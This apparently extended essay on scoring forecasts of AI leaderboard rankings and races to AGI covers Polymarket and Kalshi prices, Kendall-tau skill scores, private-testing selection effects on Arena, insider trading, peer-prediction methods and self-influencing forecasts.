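Polymarket's prices show that traders foresaw little of this. *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) recorded the prices on September 27, the day Opus 5.5 took the lead. Traders gave Google an 8% chance of having the best model at the end of October, and Anthropic a 75% chance of having it at the end of the year. By mid-October, with Argon in the lead, 吳 reported that Google's chance for the end of October was 70%.

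Google's models stayed at the top of the default board through the end of October. Taking Google as the winner, the September price has a log score of 2.53 and the mid-October price 0.36, so the same market looks poor or good depending on the day. Because answering later gives a large advantage, an organiser comparing forecasters should collect their forecasts at the same time or average each forecaster's score over every day the question was open.

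A rough calculation shows how much the release calendar matters for the year-end question. Suppose the leading company changes at random moments, on average once every g days. The chance of no change in the next t days is then e^(−t/g). The lead changed companies once in the 56 days before November 22. With g = 56, the chance of no change in the 39 days from November 22 to December 31 is 50%. With g = 180, it is 81%. One change in eight weeks is consistent with both rates, so the board's recent history isn't enough to choose between these forecasts. Knowing which companies plan a December release would help far more.

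A December release must also come early enough to be listed, because Arena lists a new model only after it has collected enough votes. A model released on the morning of December 31 would probably miss the noon check. A model that has just reached the vote threshold has a wide margin of error. Carbon's was ±10 after 4,273 votes, while Opus 4.6's was ±3 after 84,375. A late entrant of roughly equal strength is therefore more likely to lead or trail by luck.

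### The status quo forecast

The status quo forecast, used as a baseline, is that the current order will not change. It requires no knowledge of the field beyond the current table, and it is hard to beat when the ranking changes slowly.

Rank correlation can make forecasts look better than they are when a leaderboard changes little from month to month. Suppose the same ten competitors appear every month, and an average of two pairs change order from one month to the next. The status quo forecast, which copies last month's table, then has an average tau of 1 − 2 × 2/45 = 0.91. A forecaster who gets three pairs wrong on average has a tau of 0.87, which is worse than the status quo forecast even though it looks like excellent agreement on a scale from −1 to 1.

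A skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with the baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average loss)/(status quo forecast's average loss).

With Kendall's distance as the loss, the forecaster's skill is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. A score of 0 means no improvement on the status quo forecast, and 1 means perfect forecasts. The ratio should use losses averaged over many months, because in a month without any change the status quo forecast has a loss of zero and the ratio is undefined.

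The choice of which competitors to compare can also inflate a forecaster's score. Someone who predicted in mid-November that the seven models would stay in order would have had a tau of 1 on November 22 if the organiser compared only models present on both dates. But the same person would have wrongly named Muse Wonder as the third-best model. Dropping newcomers removes the events that are hardest to predict. Ranking companies instead of models largely avoids this problem, because companies enter less often. The order of companies was Google, Meta, Anthropic on both dates, so a forecast of no change was right.

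A single predicted list also doesn't show when the order is likely to change, which is the most useful thing a forecaster can know. Suppose the current order of A, B and C is ABC, and it survives a month 80% of the time on average. One forecaster gives ABC a probability of 0.80 every month and each of the other five orders 0.04. Another knows the release calendar and gives ABC 0.95 in the half of months with no planned release and 0.65 in the other half, dividing the rest equally among the other orders.

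If the second forecaster is right, both should submit the list ABC every month under any measure for single lists, so they always get the same tau. The log score distinguishes them, with an expected score of 0.822 for the first and 0.745 for the second. The gain of 0.077 nats comes entirely from knowing which months are dangerous.

The baseline for probability forecasts should therefore also be a probability forecast. A status quo forecast that gives the present order 100% has an infinite log score if the order changes, so it would be easy to beat. An organiser can instead give the present order a probability equal to the share of past periods of the same length in which the order survived. The forecaster with 0.80 above is such a baseline.

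Traders and the expert panel disagreed about how likely the leader was to stay ahead in Kalshi's coding question. In late August, 商傳媒 reported, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led LiveBench's table with 85.99 points, and the best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 83.94. Traders paid close to 60 cents for Anthropic, while the panel put OpenAI slightly ahead, at 36.7% to 35.0%. Seven of the eight panelists thought a change would most likely come from a Codex version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI uses the Codex brand for coding models and had not yet released one in the GPT-5.6 series.

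There is little reason to trust the panel over the market, though a trader who did could have bet against Anthropic for about 40 cents and expected to receive 65 cents on average. 商傳媒 calls the panel an "AI jury" of eight experts from different fields, but it names none of them and gives no record of their earlier forecasts. The market's record is not obviously better. Polymarket's traders also favoured the leader in September, and Google passed it within four days.

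### What first place is worth to developers

Developers who want first place can influence the ranking through their choice of which models to submit.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Arena let some developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the result they preferred. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, a family of open models, in April 2025.

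The best of many noisy scores will, on average, be higher than the true value, even if all the versions are equally good. The table shows how much higher if each version has a margin of ±10, like Carbon's in mid-November, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5.1 points.

| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 5.9 points |
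| 10 | 7.8 points |
| 27 | 10.2 points |

Ten points would have lifted the tenth-placed model on November 22, with 1501 points, to fifth place.

Arena disputed parts of the paper, replying that any developer may submit models for testing and that one company's decision to submit more does not make the process unfair to another. This is partly right, because the versions usually do differ, and choosing the one that voters like best is a legitimate way to improve a product. If the versions' true strengths and the measurement errors both had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, the best of 27 scores would be about 14 points above the average version. Half of that lead would be real and half would be luck, and the luck would disappear if Arena scored the published model on new votes alone. Arena could still allow private testing, but the votes that decided which version to publish must not count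 towards its public score.

The release of Llama 4 exposed a different problem. Meta advertised second place on Arena for a model called Maverick, but the version on the leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Arena said Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and Arena changed the policy. It then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

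A forecaster has to know which versions of a model count. Polymarket's questions depend on what Arena decides to list. A model can also lead a ranking before the public can use it. When Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's general index, Google had made it available only to selected users.

Selection also affects how a forecaster should read a new model's first score. Models reach the top partly by being good and partly by being lucky, and the luck tends to fade as votes accumulate. On Arena's board, Argon fell from 1525 on its debut to 1520 on November 22, Opus 5.5 from 1509 to 1507, and Muse Wonder from 1513 to 1512. These declines are in the expected direction, but they are all within the margins of error, and scores also shift when new opponents arrive, so they don't show that anyone selected a lucky result. A forecaster should still expect a small drop after a debut, which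 is a reason to favour the company whose model has been on the board for longer when two companies are within a few points of each other.

### Trading on inside knowledge

On September 27, a thousand shares of "Google has the best model at the end of October" cost about $80. By mid-October they were worth about $700, and they would pay $1,000 if Google won. Anyone at Google who knew when Argon would arrive and how well it had done in testing could have profited by buying them at the September price. That price, 8%, suggests that few people with that knowledge had traded by then, or that they had traded too little to move it.

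Private testing increases the advantage. A developer that tests an unreleased model on Arena learns roughly what score it will get on the leaderboard that settles the market. Arena's staff can also see the votes before they publish an update.

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not disclose which contracts were involved. Kalshi, as a regulated exchange, has to police insider trading, and its rules forbid trading on material nonpublic information. US derivatives law also prohibits trading on information taken in breach of a duty to its owner, so an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement to place a bet may be breaking the law.

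Some economists see a benefit in insider trading, because it moves prices towards the truth sooner. For a company that wants to know who will lead in December, a price informed by engineers at the leading laboratories would be better than one based on public rumours. But the other traders lose money to people they can't hope to beat and may stop trading, and the year-end question had only 89 traders.

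The benefit disappears when the insider can change the outcome. A manager who decides release dates could bet against their own company and hold a model back until January. The price would be accurate, but only because the manager had changed the outcome. Forecasting contests with prizes have the same problem, even under a strictly proper score, because forecasters score better if they can make their forecasts come true. Organisers of contests on AI rankings should therefore exclude anyone who helps decide when a company on the leaderboard releases its models, and anyone who can see the leaderboard's unpublished votes. Other employees could still take part without a prize, with their employer named next to their forecasts.

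## Who will get there first: scoring a race to a milestone

A leaderboard question has a closing date, and on that date some company is in first place. A race to a milestone has no fixed end date and may never have a winner. It also happens only once, so forecasters can't build a track record on it as they could on a question that repeats every month. If the milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person, people may disagree about whether anyone has won.

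### Finish lines in real questions

Races are easiest to settle when the milestone is a number. One Polymarket question is about which company will first have a model that scores 1550 on Arena's text leaderboard in 2026, with style control off. Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* gives early-June prices of 24% for Anthropic, 6% for Google, 3.8% for OpenAI and 63.5% for "None in 2026". Polymarket Explorer, under the same title, also lists an "Other" outcome for companies without a contract. With "None" and "Other" included, the outcomes cover every possibility, so the usual log and Brier scores work.

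Anthropic's 24% looks low only because most of the probability is on "None". These prices implied a 66% chance (24/36.5) that Anthropic would be first, given that some company reached 1550. Another Polymarket question, in Accrue's *Chatbot Arena how high will AI score by December 31*, covers only whether any model will reach 1550. Its price should equal 1 minus the price of "None", except that the rules differ if the leaderboard disappears for good. In that case, the first question would resolve based on another credible source, while the second would resolve to "No".

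A company can also reach a score threshold by luck. If a new model's true strength is 1545 and its first score has a margin of ±10, that score will be 1550 or more about 16% of the time. A company only has to reach the threshold once, so releasing many models gives it many chances.

Questions about AGI have vaguer finish lines. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025 and closes at the end of 2075. An early snapshot, with 61 forecasters, gave Alphabet (Google's parent company) 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026, Anthropic had moved into second place. The newer figures appear beside a question that has already resolved to "No", Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*

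Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a question titled *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* OpenAI and Microsoft led it in November 2025, although The Information mentions two other Manifold markets in which Google DeepMind was the favourite.

Some questions depend on what companies announce. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives the rules of a Kalshi contract that pays if any company officially states that it has achieved AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" do not count. The outcome in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* depends on an announcement by OpenAI.

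| Question | What counts | If nobody gets there | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: first to 1550 | Arena score in 2026 | "None in 2026" wins | None 63.5%, Anthropic 24%, Google 6% (June 2026) |
| Metaculus: first AGI | developing it | open until the end of 2075 | Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6% (June 2026) |
| Manifold: first human-level AGI | revealing it publicly | whoever has made most progress by 2030 | OpenAI/Microsoft 29%, Google 24%, Anthropic 12% (November 2025) |
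| Kalshi: any company | an explicit announcement | "No" | 64% before 2029, 73% before 2031 (June 2026) |
| Kalshi: OpenAI | OpenAI's announcement | "No" | 15% before 2027, 44% before 2030 (April 2026) |

A laboratory could develop AGI long before revealing it, or announce AGI without having built anything that others would accept as AGI. The first laboratory to develop AGI could therefore be different from the first to announce it.

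Stricter criteria reduce the room for argument but do not remove it. According to Longterm Wiki, Metaculus's question about the date of AGI requires one system to pass a Turing test, show robotic abilities and score highly on two benchmarks. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was November 8, 2030. Yet traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that a system could meet the question's criteria without deserving to be called AGI.

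Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* instead defines the milestone by a score, which must be above 95% in a system that outside customers can use. GPT-4 scores 27% on this definition and GPT-5 scores 58%.

### Scoring who and when together

Suppose laboratories A, B and C are racing to a milestone, and the organiser closes the question after five years. A forecaster estimates that A will reach the milestone at a constant rate of 0.080 per year, B at 0.048 and C at 0.072. This is the race between exponential waiting times described earlier, and the rates are proportional to the winner probabilities in the running example, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36.

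The total rate is 0.20, so the chance that nobody finishes within five years is e^(−0.20 × 5) = 0.368. The chance that the first finish comes in year k is e^(−0.2(k−1)) − e^(−0.2k), and A, B and C share it in proportion to their rates.

| Milestone reached | A first | B first | C first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.065 | 0.181 |
| Year 2 | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.148 |
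| Year 3 | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.044 | 0.122 |
| Year 4 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.099 |
| Year 5 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| Any of the five years | 0.253 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.632 |
| Nobody by the deadline | | | | 0.368 |

These sixteen outcomes cover every possibility, so the log score is strictly proper for the whole table. If C wins in year 3, the score is −ln 0.0437 = 3.13. It splits into a part for the date and a part for the winner given the date:

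−ln 0.1215 − ln 0.36 = 2.11 + 1.02 = 3.13.

If nobody finishes, the score is −ln 0.368 = 1.00 and has no winner part. If people agree that C won but disagree about whether it won in year 3 or year 4, the organiser can add C's probabilities for those two years and score −ln 0.080 = 2.53.

The date part can be split further by year. Each year without a winner adds 0.20 to this forecaster's penalty. If C wins in year 3, the date penalties are 0.20, 0.20 and 1.71, and the winner penalty is 1.02, for the same total of 3.13. An organiser can therefore publish scores every year instead of waiting for a winner. But a forecaster who says every year that success is almost impossible will lead the table until somebody succeeds, so an annual prize would reward the wrong forecasters.

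A combined score can depend much more on timing than on who wins. If the table is correct, a forecaster who has the right dates but gives each laboratory an equal chance loses only 0.014 nats on average relative to the table. A forecaster who has the right winner probabilities but a total rate of 0.05 instead of 0.20 loses 0.40 nats on average. Organisers should therefore publish the timing and winner scores separately.

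One race also provides very little evidence of anyone's skill. It would take about 540 such races to distinguish a forecast with the correct winner probabilities from one that gives every company the same probability, by the two-standard-error test used earlier. A series of smaller milestones, such as successive Arena scores, would provide more results, although the same company might win several of them for the same reason.

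An organiser could leave out the "nobody" outcome by cancelling the question if nobody finishes. Forecasters would still have a reason to report honest winner probabilities, given that somebody finishes, but no reason to think about the date. Manifold instead names whoever has made the most progress as the winner, which turns the race into a ranking at the deadline. In this example, that judgement of progress would decide the question 37% of the time.

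### When one developer already has a lead

Constant rates don't account for how close each laboratory is to the milestone. They give A a 40% chance of being the winner whether the milestone is reached early or late. If A is ahead, it should be more likely to be the winner when the finish is early, because a late finish leaves more time for B and C to catch up.

Suppose laboratory A needs one more breakthrough, and laboratories B and C need two each. Each laboratory makes its next breakthrough at a rate of 0.15 per year. A laboratory one breakthrough away can also suffer a setback, such as a failed training run, which puts it two away again. Setbacks happen at half the rate of breakthroughs.

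| | Constant rates | A ahead, with setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A wins within five years | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| B wins within five years | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C wins within five years | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Nobody finishes | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Chance that A is the winner, if someone finishes after 1 year | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| The same, after 5 years | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| The same, after 10 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The two forecasts give almost the same probability that somebody will finish, but different probabilities for who will win. If A wins after one year, the winner part of the log score is 0.24 for the forecaster who modelled the lead and 0.92 for the one who used constant rates. If C wins after five years, the scores are 1.37 and 1.02, respectively.

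Setbacks make the lead fade faster. Without them, A's chance of winning within five years would be 47% instead of 42%, and its chance of being the winner after exactly five years would be 54% instead of 49%. A forecaster who thinks one developer is ahead should also estimate how often leaders fall back.

Using constant rates also means assuming that forecasters learn nothing from waiting. Kalshi's prices suggest instead that the chance of any company announcing AGI falls from 19% in 2029 to 7% in 2030, in each case if nobody has announced before that year. A constant rate that gave a 64% chance of an announcement by the start of 2029 would imply a chance of about 33% each year until someone announced. Part of the gap may come from traders' reluctance to tie up money until 2031, but a falling rate is also reasonable for someone who does not know how hard the task is.

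For example, a forecaster might think the total rate is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.05, which gives an average of 0.20. After five years without success, the lower rate is more plausible, and the average falls to 0.10.

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a similar method for forecasting AGI that treats each period without success as a failed trial. If trials are calendar years and serious work began in 1956, 65 trials had failed by 2021. A trial can also be a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system, or in the total number of researcher-years. When computing power grows quickly, a single year contains many trials, so the chance per year can rise even while the chance per trial falls.

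### When nobody can agree who won

All of these scores need a result. If experts cannot agree on which laboratory reached AGI first, an organiser could ask them to rank the laboratories and pay them for agreeing with one another. Economists call such methods peer prediction.

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose a simple version based on Kendall's distance. Each respondent submits a ranking and is scored against every other respondent, earning 1 for each pair they both put in the same order and losing 1 for each pair they put in opposite orders. With three laboratories, each comparison scores 3 if the rankings are identical and −3 if one reverses the other.

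Honest reporting can raise a respondent's score. Suppose each respondent has private evidence about every pair, and it points the right way 70% of the time. If A and B are equally likely to be ahead beforehand, a colleague's evidence agrees with the respondent's with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Honest reporting therefore scores an average of 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 per pair, while reversing the order scores an average of −0.16.

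The general condition has three parts. Before anyone sees evidence, every ordering of the competitors must be equally plausible. The errors must not depend on which competitor is which. And evidence that puts two competitors in their true order must be more likely than the same evidence with those two swapped. If this condition holds and a respondent's colleagues are honest, an honest report gives the respondent at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as any other report. Honest reporting therefore also suits respondents who only need to pass a threshold, such as a minimum score for being hired again.

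The first part fails when one of the companies is famous. Suppose everyone starts out 90% sure that A is ahead of B, and one respondent's evidence points to B. A is still 79% likely to be ahead, and a colleague who honestly reports their own evidence is 62% likely to say A, so the respondent earns more by saying A too. If everyone reasons this way, the organiser learns only which company had the better reputation.

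Respondents can also raise their scores by agreeing on a ranking in advance. If everyone lists the laboratories alphabetically, each earns 3 per colleague, compared with 0.48 for honest answers in the example. Chen and colleagues prevent this by shuffling and relabelling the items, which works for anonymous answers from AI models but not for companies that respondents can recognise. They also warn about cheap signals, which are shared information that has nothing to do with quality, such as an author's institution when people rank papers. Press coverage could be such a signal for laboratories. A comparison that only one respondent makes cannot earn anything.

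A different formula would not remove the need for evidence that favours the true order. Chen and colleagues prove this for fixed rules that compare a respondent only with a colleague and reward agreement in the right direction. If this part of the condition fails, there is a case in which no such rule makes honesty the best response.

Another test of the method used real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Payments fell as one person's ranking was scrambled, but honest rankings were no more likely than scrambled ones to reach some payment levels. People's tastes in sushi are weak evidence of how the method would work for a contest between companies whose reputations everyone knows.

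Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) earlier proposed, in *Carrot and Stick*, a payment that needs only one comparison from each person. Suppose one person judges whether A is ahead of B, a second whether C is ahead of B, and a third whether C is ahead of A. The first person gains 2 for matching the second person's answer and loses 2 for matching the third's. Someone who finds A ahead of B has reason to think that A is strong and B is weak, so they expect to match the second person more often than the third.

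If everybody always answers yes, the bonus and penalty cancel. But respondents who recognise the laboratories can still agree on a fixed ranking, which earns 0.67 on average over the three pairs. Honest answers that are right 70% of the time earn about 0.11.

For AGI, it is more practical to settle the result with a poll or panel and have forecasters predict its verdict. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* does this by repeating a poll every year until more than half of respondents say AGI existed in the previous year. The poll result is public, so the ordinary scoring rules apply again. Voters should not hold bets on the result.

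### When the forecast changes the race

A published forecast that A is winning may bring A more investors and better recruits. It could also hurt A by drawing regulators' attention or spurring rivals to spend more. Either way, the forecast affects the event it predicts, but the proof that a score is proper assumes it doesn't.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.30 + 0.25p, where p is the published forecast. A forecast of 0.40 is then accurate, because publishing it makes A's chance exactly 0.40. But a forecast of 0.35 has a lower expected Brier loss, 0.239 rather than 0.240 when counting only the squared error for A, because publishing it makes the race slightly easier to predict.

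The distortion is severe when the forecast has a stronger effect on the race. If A's chance is 0.10 + 0.75p, where p is the forecast, a forecast of 0.40 is still accurate and still has an expected loss of 0.24. A forecast of 0 cuts A's chance to 0.10 and has an expected loss of only 0.10, the lowest of any forecast, so the forecaster scores best by discouraging A.

One forecaster rarely has that much influence. If the weaker effect applies and the organiser publishes the average of 78 forecasts, the size of Metaculus's group in June, each person's best report moves only from 0.40 to 0.3997 when the others report 0.40. Sealing the forecasts until the race ends removes the effect, but then nobody can use them in the meantime.

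There is little evidence of how large the effect is. The Polymarket question about 1550 had $66,000 of trading by June, and investors can already see leaderboards and company accounts. *AI 2027*, a published scenario of a race to AGI and beyond, calls its leading company OpenBrain, a fictional name, to avoid singling out a real one. This shows that its writers worried about naming a leader, but it isn't evidence that naming one has any effect.

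Organisers can also ask for forecasts that depend on a decision. In Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, 15 forecasters expected AGI in May 2030 if three laboratories held back their systems' capabilities and in April 2028 if they did not. A government could learn more from that difference than from knowing which developer is the favourite. But the laboratories did not hold back, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast and nobody will score it. The gap might also reflect other differences between worlds where laboratories hold back and worlds where they do not, so it does not measure the effect of holding back.

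As with leaderboards, people inside a developer can influence the result. A question that depends on an announcement is especially easy to manipulate, because a company can settle it with a press release. In April, a thousand Kalshi shares in OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 cost about $150 and would pay $1,000 if it did. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* describes a similar Polymarket question that relies on several sources but has no rule for cases where they disagree.

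An organiser should therefore exclude insiders, as in a leaderboard contest, and choose a milestone that an outside tester can measure, so that a developer can't win just by announcing that it has got there.
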